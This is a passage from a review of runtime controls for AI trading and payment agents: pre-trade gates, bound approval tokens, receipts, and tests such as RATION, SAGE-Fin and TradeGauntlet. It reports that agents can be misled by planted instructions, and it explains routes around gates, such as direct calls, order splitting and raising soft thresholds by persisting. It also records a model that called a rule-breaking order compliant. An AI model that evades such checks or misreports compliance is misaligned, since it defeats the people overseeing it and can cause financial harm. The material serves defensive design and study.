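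The advisory agent is allowed to read deal files and to delegate work, so either action would pass a check on its own. The policy function returns 1 because the request would connect the two sides, and the system can then block the request before the trading agent receives anything. This depends on someone having labelled the deal file correctly, because $\Sigma$ contains no warning if the file has no label.

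When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

$$1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

The formula treats the rules as independent. Ten rules that each return 5% give a combined figure of about 40%, so the system might block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The paper acknowledges this problem, and that nobody yet has the data to check whether a score of 5% means a 5% chance of a violation. For a trading limit, a yes-or-no check is easier to test and defend than a probability score.

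The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, where two of the authors work. The product's shared record can lag slightly behind events. The authors think this is good enough for most rules, but that the product may miss violations when many agents act at once, as with three simultaneous $4,000 orders. Agents call the rule-checking engine before each step, which by the authors' definition counts as enforcement only if an agent cannot act without making the call. The authors also assume that agents do not plan ways to reach a forbidden result while staying under every limit, and they call this assumption fragile.

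### Testing cumulative limits

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that enforces cumulative limits. When a user gives an agent a task, a language model extracts any limits in the request. These can restrict a value ("send this only to Alice"), the size of a single action ("at most $200 per transfer") or a total across actions. Ordinary code then checks every tool call before it runs and blocks any that would break a limit.

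RATION also compares the agent's behaviour with past runs of similar tasks. It restricts the agent to tools that appeared in those runs and sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the values from those runs.

The researchers added these controls one group at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads:

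| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus behaviour thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits on totals blocked more than half of the attacks that got past the limits on single actions. The gain was much smaller on telecom tasks, where the attack success rate fell from 17.2% to 14.7%. The AgentDyn agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model that is easily misled by planted instructions. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted every attack on that benchmark without any defence.

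GPT-5.4 did not resist the attacks in another benchmark's finance tasks, which include trading shares, options and cryptocurrencies. On those tasks, RATION as a whole cut successful attacks from 32.8% to 10.3%, and agents completed more of their users' tasks while under attack. Du and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement came from cumulative limits.

Before using this design for trading, a firm would need to make it keep totals for each account. RATION's totals restart with each task, so three $4,000 purchases, each prompted by a different article, would not trigger a $10,000 limit. The firm should also write its limits into the settings itself, because if RATION's language model twice fails to extract them in a valid form, the system runs without them instead of stopping.

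The behaviour thresholds are soft blocks. When the agent exceeds one, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half. An agent that persists can therefore raise its limit from 8 calls to 12 and then 18. This avoids interrupting legitimate work too often, but it leaves the decision to an agent that may have been misled. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead when one is available.

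### The tool call as the enforcement point

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how similar controls worked in a real financial business. The agents checked the identities of people applying for consumer credit, using tools to retrieve credit records, verify documents and look up the company's policies. The system did not trade, but it had the same basic problem as a trading agent. The model calls tools in the middle of its reasoning, and normally nothing checks a call before it takes effect.

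Guda and colleagues enforce rules in the tool-call layer, the software that runs the tools. This layer can inspect each call, check whether the agent is authorised to make it, and record it. For trading, checking the call has a clear advantage over checking an earlier message, because the call contains the actual quantity and price limit that the broker will receive.

The most useful change was to require a case number on every tool call. The company already had logs, but its auditors could not connect them to particular applicants. With the case number, they could find every document and policy behind a decision. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas the earlier process typically took two to three days. That speed came from automating the work and is weak evidence of how well the enforcement point stopped mistakes. The evidence is also the paper's own account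 of an unnamed company whose records are confidential.

The company at first gave its agents broad credentials because its login systems were designed for employees and could not limit a credential to one agent's task. An access review found permissions that nobody could justify, although no agent had misused them. A trading firm could easily make the same mistake by giving a broker key that can place orders to an agent that only needs prices.

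Engineers had to change and retest every existing tool to make it accept a case number. Guda and colleagues conclude that firms should design tools for auditing from the start, because a logging system added later cannot recover information the tools never received.

The company dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but a person had to approve the new policy before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and asked customers for checks they no longer needed. The system's monitoring missed the problem, and internal auditors discovered it.

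In trading, such a delay could be more dangerous. If a risk committee lowered the approval threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, the gate would keep releasing $8,000 orders until someone approved the change. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person while an update is pending. The gate would then hold every order between $5,000 and $10,000 for review, which avoids relying on either the old limit or an unchecked new one.

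The company needed a working phone number and a working e-mail address to confirm an applicant's identity. About one in nine applicants lacked at least one of these and could not use the automated system. The company considered a separate process for them but decided it would cost too much.

**Routes around the gate.** Guda and colleagues also published a mathematical proof that their audit procedure marks a case as complete only if the agents followed all five control rules. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the gate. A script that calls a service directly breaks this assumption and leaves no record, so the procedure could mark a case as complete even though the agents broke the rules. Guda and colleagues consider such direct calls the main way the system fails in practice. A trading firm can at least look for them by comparing the gate's log with the broker's own list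 of orders. Any order missing from the log reached the broker by another route.

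## Authority-Inference Separation and SAGE-Fin: approvals tied to one exact order

In Redpanda's demonstration, the agent that submits an order could still change it after a person has approved it, so the trade submitted might not be the one approved. An approval can also become outdated, for example if the client withdraws money before the order is sent. An agent might use one approval twice, or mistake a reservation of risk budget for permission to trade, when the reservation only stops other trades from using up the firm's limits.

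European payment law guards against altered payments. When a customer confirms an online payment, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the bank to show the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept the code only for that payment. A trade has more terms than a payment, and the facts behind it change faster. Two designs from 2026, Authority-Inference Separation and SAGE-Fin, try to extend this protection to financial agents.

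### How Authority-Inference Separation approves an order

In Gong and colleagues' design, a model's reasoning (inference) never gives it permission (authority) to act. The account from the earlier example is worth $1,000,000 in total, holds 2,400 shares of one company at $50 each (12%), and has a 20% limit on any single company. The agent now proposes to rebalance this holding to 18% by buying 1,200 more shares for $60,000, and the firm requires a risk officer's approval.

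**The intent.** The agent cannot send this order to the broker. It can only fill in a financial action intent, a record with fixed fields:

| Fields | Contents for this order |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | The agent's registered ID and the named person who answers for it |
| Mandate and policy | Client mandate, version 3; risk policy, version 12 |
| Action | Buy 1,200 shares at no more than $50 on a named exchange |
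| Constraints and approval | The 20% limit, an expiry time and the risk officer's approval |
| Sources and reasons | The model version, the data it used and its explanation |

The explanation may help someone investigate the trade later, but it has no effect on whether the order goes ahead.

**The decision.** The control plane, which is ordinary code that the agent cannot change, then computes

$$C(I, G, A, P_v, Q, S_t, H) \in \{(\tau, r),\ (\bot, r)\}$$

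Here $I$ is the intent, $G$ is the set of records linking the agent to its owner and to the firm's approved risk appetite, $A$ is the mandate, and $P_v$ is the current version of the policy. $Q$ records the quality of the agent's data, $S_t$ is the current state of the account, and $H$ is the human approval. The result is a token $\tau$ or a refusal $\bot$, each with a reason code $r$. The purchase would bring the holding to 18%, and the risk officer is an eligible approver, so the control plane issues a token.

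The control plane fails closed, so it approves no orders during an outage. A firm that wants a manual route for outages has to set it up in advance, with its own approvers and records. Otherwise, staff may improvise one that bypasses every check.

The control plane writes the intent in a standard form and computes its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the intent changes. Without the standard form, "1200" and "1,200" would give different hashes. The control plane then signs a token containing the hash, the agent's ID, the mandate, the approval, the policy version, the order's route, an expiry time and a single-use number.

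**The second check.** An execution adapter, the component that deals with the broker, computes the hash again from the order it is about to send. It sends the order only if four conditions hold:

$$\text{Verify}(\tau) \;\land\; \text{Bind}(\tau, h(I)) \;\land\; t < t_{\text{exp}} \;\land\; \text{Unused}(n_\tau)$$

The signature must be genuine, the hash $h(I)$ must match the one in the token, the time $t$ must be before the expiry $t_{\text{exp}}$, and the number $n_\tau$ must be unused. The adapter checks the number and marks it as used in a single step, so two simultaneous copies cannot both pass. It also confirms that the policy version is still in force.

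Now suppose that a software bug or a planted instruction changes the order from 1,200 shares to 2,000 after the approval. The purchase would take the holding to 22%, but the adapter doesn't need to calculate this. The new order has a different hash, so the adapter refuses it. Other changes fail in other ways:

| What happens after the approval | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The quantity changes from 1,200 to 2,000 | Hash |
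| The agent also writes the new hash into the token | Signature |
| The order waits until the token has expired | Expiry |
| The agent submits the same token twice | Single-use number |
| The risk committee lowers the limit in policy version 13 | Policy version |

The adapter would also refuse an order for 1,100 shares, even though a smaller purchase is within the limit. STEWARD's code can shrink an order after the Risk Manager has approved it, but here any change requires a new token. This stricter rule will sometimes delay a harmless trade.

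### The test with 36 attacks

Gong and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios for each of four areas: corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. In each area, two scenarios were legitimate, nine were attacks, and in one the action went through but the other side did not deliver the service.

They ran all 48 cases through three setups. In one, the agent reached the execution adapter with no control. Another had checks in the orchestration layer, the software that runs the agent and passes on its requests. The third was the full design. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, with four cases of each type:

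| Attack | No control | Orchestration checks | Full design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amount above the limit | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden asset | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expired mandate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing approval | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated policy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Planted instruction | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recipient changed after the check | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Route changed after the check | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Approved action repeated | 4 | 4 | 0 |
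| **Total** | **36** | **20** | **0** |

All three setups accepted all eight legitimate cases. The orchestration checks did well when the request was wrong from the start but failed when something changed afterwards, because nothing connected the check to the action that followed.

The test used no language model. Each attack began with a harmful request already made, because the test examined how the controls handle such requests. A live model would have shown how often agents make them, which the test was not meant to measure.

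The zero follows largely from the design. An adapter that compares hashes must refuse an altered order unless its code has a bug, and a setup without single-use numbers must accept a repeated one. Gong and colleagues write that they expected such all-or-nothing results. The figure of 20 depends on which attacks they chose. With twice as many repeated actions, it would have been 24 out of 40.

The test therefore checked whether the code follows the design, which is useful because a programmer could easily leave a field such as the exchange out of the hash. It did not cover stolen signing keys, colluding approvers, a compromised control plane or many simultaneous requests. It also included only eight legitimate cases, all straightforward, so it gives little evidence of how many legitimate trades the design would block in practice.

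### One approval, two tokens

Single-use numbers prevent an agent from reusing a token, but the agent may be able to get a second token for the same approval. Suppose the risk officer approves a purchase of 600 shares and the broker completes it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent treats the order as failed and submits a new intent with the same approval attached. If the control plane issues a new token, the account buys another 600 shares. The holding rises from 12% to 15% and then to 18%, so the 20% limit doesn't block the second purchase.

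Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat requests in this way. They gave three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and left the outcome of each uncertain. The agents made an equivalent request again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when a confirmation went missing, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A system that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for every repeated request.

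The remedy is to keep a permanent record of each approval and how many times the agent may use it, so that a repeated request leads back to the existing record and gets no new permission. Xu and colleagues built two versions, one that sends the agent's software a signed document and one that keeps everything on a server. Both blocked all the repeats, so the protection comes from the record, not the form of the token. In Gong and colleagues' design, the intent includes a reference to the approval, so the control plane could keep such a record. However, their conditions for execution require only an unused token number.

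The broker also has to help prevent duplicate orders. If the firm's system crashes after sending an order, its own record cannot show whether the broker received it. Xu and colleagues therefore attach the same key to every attempt to send that order, and the receiving system must return the earlier result instead of acting again. When they tested a receiving system that ignored the key, it acted on duplicates.

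### Approvals that go out of date

The adapter checks the order but not the account. Suppose the client withdraws $150,000 in cash after the control plane issues the token for 1,200 shares. The account is now worth $850,000, and the purchase would bring the holding to $180,000, or 21.2% of the account. The order hasn't changed and the token is still valid, so the adapter sends the order and the account exceeds its limit. A short expiry time makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

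*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in insurance. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the insurer should no longer pay based on it.

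The design separates the approval, a recorded decision by a person or authorised agent, from the allowance, which is the system's current permission to act on it. The system stores every fact the decision relied on. If any of them changes, the allowance ends and the system evaluates the case again. Restoring the estimate to $4,800 would not revive the old allowance, because the change stays in the log.

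Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of the amount just before payment would also catch the $7,200 claim. Stored facts are more useful when no threshold is involved. In another of their examples, a senior underwriter approves a property policy after reviewing three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An inspector then reports a fourth exception, which the approval does not cover.

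The designers must decide which facts are relevant to an approval. In five test cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, a version that reacted to any change in the file re-evaluated decisions 74 times and cancelled five allowances needlessly. A version that watched only relevant facts did neither. But if the designers omit a relevant fact and it changes, the system leaves an outdated approval in force.

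This choice is harder in trading because prices change constantly. An approval tied to the exact share price would lapse within seconds, so it is better to tie it to conditions, such as a price of at most $50 and a holding of at most 20% after the trade.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 handwritten cases with no live agent. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after it was given. A system that never rechecked approvals missed all 15. Their design caught all of them, stopping 14 actions before they took effect and compensating for one that already had. Compensating would be harder for a trading firm, because it can usually only trade back at the new price.

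The comparison favors the new design because the other system could not recheck anything. The extra safety also required more human review, with the number of actions sent to a person rising from 5 to 14 out of 43.

### SAGE-Fin's separate receipts

SAGE-Fin, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, designed for financial agents, rechecks conditions like these when the agent acts. It also issues a different kind of permission, called a receipt, for each kind of effect:

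| Receipt | What it permits | What cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Sending a response to a customer | A record that the agent asked a clarifying question |
| ExecAuth | Sending an instruction to a broker or exchange | A reservation of risk budget |
| Deploy | Putting a risk rule into force | A successful test of the rule |

Each adapter accepts only its own kind of receipt. For the purchase of 1,200 shares, a trading system might first reserve $60,000 of risk budget so that other orders cannot use it. The reservation does not confirm that the price is current or that the trade still meets the limits. In one prototype case, an agent proposed buying Apple shares because their price had been rising. The system reserved the budget but refused to authorise the trade, because the evidence was out of date and the proposal lacked risk controls and a proper test on past data.

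Like a token in Gong and colleagues' design, a receipt covers one exact order and has an expiry time. It can also contain conditions on the account and the market, which the adapter checks when the receipt is used. If the receipt for the 1,200 shares required the holding to stay within 20%, the client's withdrawal would make it invalid. Once a receipt is invalid, the system has to evaluate the trade again and issue a new receipt, rather than attach new evidence to the old one.

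To decide how much an agent may do, SAGE-Fin takes the lowest of several levels:

$$A = \min(A_{\text{base}},\ A_{\text{evidence}},\ A_{\text{state}},\ A_{\text{market}})$$

The four terms stand for what this type of trade normally allows, what the available evidence supports, what the current state of the account and the firm's policies permits, and what an optional model of market stress allows. For trading, the levels run from "blocked" through analysis and simulated trades to small live trades. If the agent has no estimate of trading costs, for example, the evidence may support only a simulated trade. A strong buy signal cannot make up for the missing estimate. In the Self-Driving Portfolio's weighted score, by contrast, good returns could offset poor compliance.

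The prototype approved a small purchase of Microsoft shares under normal conditions, with a maximum position of 0.5%. It refused the same purchase when the cap for that share fell to 0.1%, when losses had passed their limit and when the market was under stress.

The deploy receipt is for changes to the rules themselves. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent". The instruction doesn't specify whether to measure the fall over a day or a month, what to do if the figures are out of date, or how to undo a false alarm. Someone must settle these points and turn the instruction into code. The firm then tests the code on past cases and runs it in shadow mode, where its decisions are not enforced. The system issues a receipt only after the rule's owner has approved the rule, and the receipt is valid for that exact version.

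SAGE-Fin's prototype doesn't record used receipts, so an agent could use one receipt to send the same order twice. Gong and colleagues' single-use numbers would prevent that, but their adapter doesn't recheck the account. A firm would need both single-use numbers and an account recheck.

### Evidence for SAGE-Fin

Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases with an expected decision for each. They produced 576 of them by combining conditions such as the age of the data, the state of the market and the size of the position. In all 616 cases, the prototype and a separate reference program agreed on whether to approve the action.

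As in Gong and colleagues' test, the same people wrote the rules and the expected answers, and no language model was involved. The perfect score shows only that the two programs implement the same rules. Tang and colleagues do not claim it shows that the rules are right or would make trading safer.

In the test, the full rules rejected 587 cases. A version that checked everything when it issued a receipt but nothing afterwards approved 61 of those. In eight cases written to test the recheck, a receipt was valid at first but conditions then worsened, and the full version refused all eight. The recheck therefore catches problems that the first check cannot, although the 61 cases don't measure how often this would happen in a real market.

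The evidence from real use comes from customer service at a digital-asset platform that Tang and colleagues do not name. They describe three failures of the system that the platform used before SAGE-Fin:

- A customer asked how to reset their identity verification, discussed something else and then asked again. The agent repeated its earlier answer, although the first one had evidently not solved the problem.
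- The agent quoted a fee from the general price list to a customer whose fee depended on their account tier.
- A customer's repeated question reached the last stage of the process, and the agent continued although the system had no record of where to send the case next.

A second analyst confirmed that the old system caught none of the three cases. Tang and colleagues worked out afterwards what SAGE-Fin's rules would have required, so the cases illustrate the problem but do not show that SAGE-Fin solves it.

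The platform later used SAGE-Fin to check responses to real customers. A review team independent of the developers judged it very useful, and users' feedback was also strongly positive. Tang and colleagues publish no figures for errors caught, good answers blocked or delays. The parts of SAGE-Fin that control trades and risk rules have run only as a prototype.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a shared transaction record that many computers maintain, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. An agent with the private key to an ordinary blockchain wallet can move everything in it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) ranks this arrangement, typical of early trading scripts, lowest on its scale of control. A firm can instead keep its assets in a smart-contract wallet, which moves them only if the wallet's rules allow it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments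 between agents, also describes a simpler option, in which the owner grants the agent an allowance of a particular asset.

In Gong and colleagues' design, such a contract can do the execution adapter's job. It checks the token, transfers the asset and marks the number as used in a single step, so if any part fails, none of it takes effect. Other organisations can also verify the transfer without relying on the firm's logs.

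A smart contract can even make a transaction depend on its result. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built a wallet for agents that does this. Before signing, the system simulates the transaction and calculates the minimum that the wallet or the payee must receive. The wallet then runs the real transaction and reverses it if the amount received is below that minimum.

This catches attacks that leave the order unchanged. In one group of tests, an agent paid an approved payee in a token whose owner could charge a fee on transfers. After the check, the owner raised the fee from zero to between 30% and 90%. The wallet sent exactly the approved amount, so comparing hashes would not have revealed the problem, but the payee would have received as little as a tenth of that amount. The wallet reversed all ten payments.

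Ghosh tested 50 cases in which an attacker changed conditions between the check and the transaction. A version that only simulated the transaction beforehand missed all 50 attacks. With the full system, the attacker gained nothing in any case. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the result shows which kinds of attack the method stops, but not how well it would work against attacks designed by others.

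The wallet was weaker against slow losses. In another group of tests, an attacker led the agent into 20 to 30 trades that each lost about 1.8%, less than the 3% that the policy allowed. Nine of ten such attacks made money. A $5,000 cap on total losses per session kept the attacker's gain below $4,800, compared with up to $10,800 without the guard. As with Redpanda's three $4,000 orders, only a limit on the total could catch this pattern.

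Share trading offers no equivalent, because an exchange does not let a customer see the result of a trade and then cancel it. A limit price gives part of the protection by making the purchase conditional on the price. A firm has more control over its own databases. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that runs an approved change provisionally and compares the result with what the approver accepted. In the paper's example, a request to mark an invoice as paid also created a notification that nobody had approved, so the system cancelled both. A firm could use the same method when someone updates the risk limits in its gate.

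### What a blockchain cannot establish

Much of what matters about an approval happens outside the blockchain and is not recorded on it. Gong and colleagues examined 1,193 payments on Base, a public blockchain, that appeared to use x402, a payment standard for software. The payments totalled $471, with a median of ten cents. Anyone can see who paid whom, how much and when the permission expired, but not whether an AI agent or a person started the payment, whether a firm had authorised it, or whether the buyer received anything in return.

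Valid signatures also cannot show that the signers understood what they approved. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers altered what the signers saw on their screens, so the signers unknowingly authorised a different transaction. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that the signers did not verify the full details on the separate hardware device that held their keys.

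Tying an approval to one exact order does not help if the approver sees a different order. This happened at Bybit, where several people independently approved the transaction and their signatures were valid for exactly the one that went through. An agent can also mislead an approver without hacking anything. In Bhadane and colleagues' property example, the agent summarised three separate exceptions as one material issue, and a junior underwriter approved the policy based on that summary.

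The approval screen should therefore display the same record that the system hashes and signs, not the agent's description of it. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch does this by displaying the approved changes and signing that same content. The screen must also run on software that neither the agent nor outside attackers can alter. Otherwise, it could show approvers one transaction while they sign another, as happened at Bybit.

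Smart contracts have practical drawbacks too. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an earlier paper by Gong, calls controls on a blockchain rigid, expensive and often too public for a firm's internal policies. It recommends putting spending caps, approved assets and approved counterparties close to the wallet, and leaving rules that need interpretation outside the blockchain. Whoever holds the key that can upgrade the contract may also have more power over the money than any trader. Mistakes are harder to correct because transfers are final.

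Gong and colleagues consider a blockchain most useful when several organisations need a common record, and less useful when one firm controls all the systems involved. A fund manager whose agent buys ordinary shares through a broker is much closer to the second case. The manager can get the signed token, the single-use number and the second check from an ordinary server that holds the broker credential.

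## TradeGauntlet and Survivability-Aware Execution: what pre-trade checks prevent and cost

The tests of bound approvals did not show how often a gate stops a working agent, or how much legitimate trading it prevents. Two studies from 2026 give some figures. *TradeGauntlet*, published in November, tested language models in a simulated market with and without pre-trade checks. A March paper tested Survivability-Aware Execution, a gate for trading cryptocurrency futures, by adding forbidden orders to a replay of real prices.

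### A simulated order book

An exchange's order book lists offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, called resting orders. TradeGauntlet simulates the book for one security, with other traders offering 10 lots (trading units) at each of three buying prices and three selling prices. Sessions with a language model last 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model receives the book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reason any order was refused, and replies with new orders.

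Each model had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. In half the sessions, the prompt also included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

The size limits depend on the "reference depth", the typical quantity that other traders offer at the best prices, which is about 10 lots. The per-order gate refuses an order that

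- is larger than twice the reference depth;
- would give the account resting orders at a third price on the same side;
- would trade against one of the account's own resting orders.

The aggregate gate makes the same checks and also limits the total. If the account already has $R$ lots resting on one side and the reference depth is $d$, a new order for $q$ lots passes only if

$$R + q \le 2d$$

The paper's example is a trader who wants to display 60 lots. The per-order gate rejects a single 60-lot order but accepts six 10-lot orders at the same price, because each is below the limit of 20. The aggregate gate accepts two and rejects the third, which would bring the total to 30. Redpanda's dollar threshold needed a running total for the same reason. Exchanges have used such limits too. Cboe Digital's *Risk Controls* described a position limit that counted orders still waiting to trade and rejected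 any order that would exceed it.

TradeGauntlet also has surveillance rules, which search the orders afterwards for suspicious patterns and raise an alert when they find one. Unlike a gate, these rules can't stop an order, and their alerts usually come after the trade.

### Haiku and Sonnet as market makers

The researchers ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The buying task produced no alerts. In market making, every alert was for a self-trade, in which the model's new order traded against its own resting order.

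A self-trade does not change who owns the security, but it can make the market look busier than it is. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, generally accepts unintentional self-trades under its rule *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, but it requires firms to have procedures to detect and prevent a pattern of them from a single algorithm.

The table compares market-making sessions with no gate to sessions with the aggregate gate. "Fills" is the average number of lots that a model both bought and sold, so buying 20 and selling 15 counts as 15.

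| Model and prompt | Sessions with a self-trade, no gate | With gate | Fills, no gate | With gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The gate stopped every self-trade but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-trades without a detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and it lost 2.8 lots per session because of the reminder, with no detectable benefit. A firm that changes its agent's model therefore can't assume that an old prompt rule will work the same way. Retesting doesn't have to be expensive, since all 1,680 sessions cost $18.60.

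The aggregate gate refused 89 of Sonnet's market-making orders. Of these, 63 would have added a quote at a third price, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and 9 would have exceeded the limit on the total. The paper does not give a cause for the remaining refusal. A firm that only wanted to prevent self-trades could drop the limit on price levels, which caused most of the refusals, and would probably recover some of the lost trading. However, the number of refusals does not measure how much trading each rule prevented.

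### Why zero alerts say little about the agent

With the gate on, neither model triggered an alert, but the gate refuses every order that would cause a self-trade, so there were no self-trades for surveillance to detect. Sonnet still submitted 16 orders that would have caused one.

The limit on total size has a similar effect. The gate caps the total at twice the reference depth, or 20 lots, while the surveillance rule for large totals needs at least three times the depth, or 30 lots. An agent behind the gate therefore can't trigger that alert. A test confirmed this by running the same script, which split 60 lots into six orders, under both gates. The rule flagged all 40 runs with the per-order gate and none with the aggregate gate.

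A firm that judged its agent by alerts would therefore not know what the agent might do if the gate failed or a spare broker key let it send orders directly. To assess that, the firm also needs to record refused orders. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted them in a simulated market where code checked every order against trading rules. The code refused 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3, though a count of executed violations would have been zero for all three.

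Refusal counts can also be misleading. Astra placed no orders in more than 40% of its sessions, and those sessions counted as having no refusals. Some refusals depended on facts missing from the prompt, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. Others were clearly the model's mistake. An older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted that a 15.4% price rise exceeded the 10% daily limit, then submitted a sell order at that price and said the order complied with the rules.

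Luo and colleagues also tested whether language models could perform the gate's checks. Four models judged whether 256 recorded orders were acceptable, half of which the code had refused. Given the rules, the account and the order, the models wrongly accepted between 6% and 20% of the refused orders. When Claude Fable also saw the trader's explanation, its error rate rose from 6% to 15%. The rate fell to under 2% when Fable was told to check the order explicitly. These effects were clear only for Fable. Song's experiment on software and documents found that hiding the proposer's reasoning made little difference.

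All the wrong acceptances involved cash, holdings or leverage, which ordinary code can calculate exactly. This supports applying fixed limits before the risk agent gives its assessment, as STEWARD does.

### False alarms and lost trades

TradeGauntlet used a computer search to find manipulative strategies that escaped all the fixed surveillance rules. A statistical detector trained on example sessions then caught all 2,400 test sessions of these strategies, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate large market maker. It flagged none of the 400 sessions of other legitimate traders.

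The perfect catch rate is weak evidence, because the researchers trained the detector on strategies of the same kind. The false alarms are a more practical concern, because at that rate a firm running 20 such market-making sessions a day would have three false alerts to investigate. The alerts would all concern one honest trader, so staff might start to ignore them. Adding two simpler detectors raised the false alarms to 23 in 100 and caught no more of the searched strategies.

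The aggregate gate reduced what the strategies could gain by roughly 40% under the paper's main assumptions about how prices react to orders. When only orders near the best price affected prices, the reduction was between 0% and 24%. The paper's tests in another market simulator suggest that this second assumption is more realistic.

These limits can also restrict legitimate traders. In tests with scripts that bought gradually or made markets, a total limit of twice the reference depth hardly affected the gradual buyers or a small market maker. Halving the limit reduced the share of its order that one buyer completed by 20 percentage points, and the two larger market makers almost stopped trading.

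Lost volume can also exaggerate the harm. One market maker, which left its orders in the book for longer, traded 31% less volume under the looser limit but had no detectable loss of profit. It also held fewer lots on average and so took less risk.

The check that most reduced the large market maker's trading was a limit on cancellations, which both gates apply. Once an account has placed at least 20 orders in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them, the gate blocks new orders. A market maker has to keep cancelling and replacing its quotes as prices move, so normal behaviour can trigger this check. A short test alone would have badly understated the effect. In 12-minute sessions with the aggregate gate, the large market maker traded 14% less than without it, but in one-hour sessions it traded 75% less because the check repeatedly locked it out.

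Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, measured a similar trade-off for a whole portfolio. A program traded three simulated assets using simple price and news signals, and a gate reduced any position above the limit:

| Largest position allowed | Return | Worst fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| 35% | 42.3% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 2.6% |

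The strictest setting cut the return almost in half and avoided a small additional fall. Xue changed a limit on turnover at the same time, so the position limit may not explain the whole difference. Across 120 other simulated markets, the 35% gate lowered the average return by 4.5 percentage points and the worst fall by 1.5 points.

The gate's results were less consistent on real prices. Xue tested it on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether in four overlapping two-year periods. In the period that began with the 2021–2023 slump, the gate cut the loss from 35.1% to 15.9%. In the other three, the program earned more without the gate, and in two of those its worst fall was also smaller without it.

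### Allow, limit or block

Survivability-Aware Execution (SAE) is a gate for trades in perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a cryptocurrency's price with leverage. At a leverage of 5, a trader who puts up $10,000 buys a $50,000 position, so if the price falls 10%, they lose $5,000, half of what they put up.

In Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, the gate sits between the trading strategy and the program that submits orders. It can allow a request, block it or limit it. To limit a request $a_{\text{req}}$, it substitutes the nearest order in the permitted set $F$:

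$$a_{\text{SAE}} = \arg\min_{a \in F} D(a, a_{\text{req}})$$

The distance $D$ can take into account leverage, position size and the rate of orders. For leverage alone, the formula reduces to taking the smaller of the requested leverage and the cap:

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \min(L_{\text{req}}, L_{\text{cap}})$$

The cap falls when the market is volatile, the account is losing money or the request comes from an untrusted source. In the paper's example, the normal cap is 3. The gate cuts it to a third because the market is in an extreme state, and then halves it because the request comes from a plug-in of doubtful origin and a security monitor has raised an alert:

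$$L_{\text{cap}} = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The gate then raises this figure to a minimum of 1, so a requested leverage of 5 becomes 1. The trader's $50,000 position shrinks to $10,000, and a 10% fall costs $1,000 instead of $5,000. But the minimum also allows a position twice as large as the formula would. A firm that wants a cap below 1 has to remove that minimum.

### A small loss despite many successful attacks

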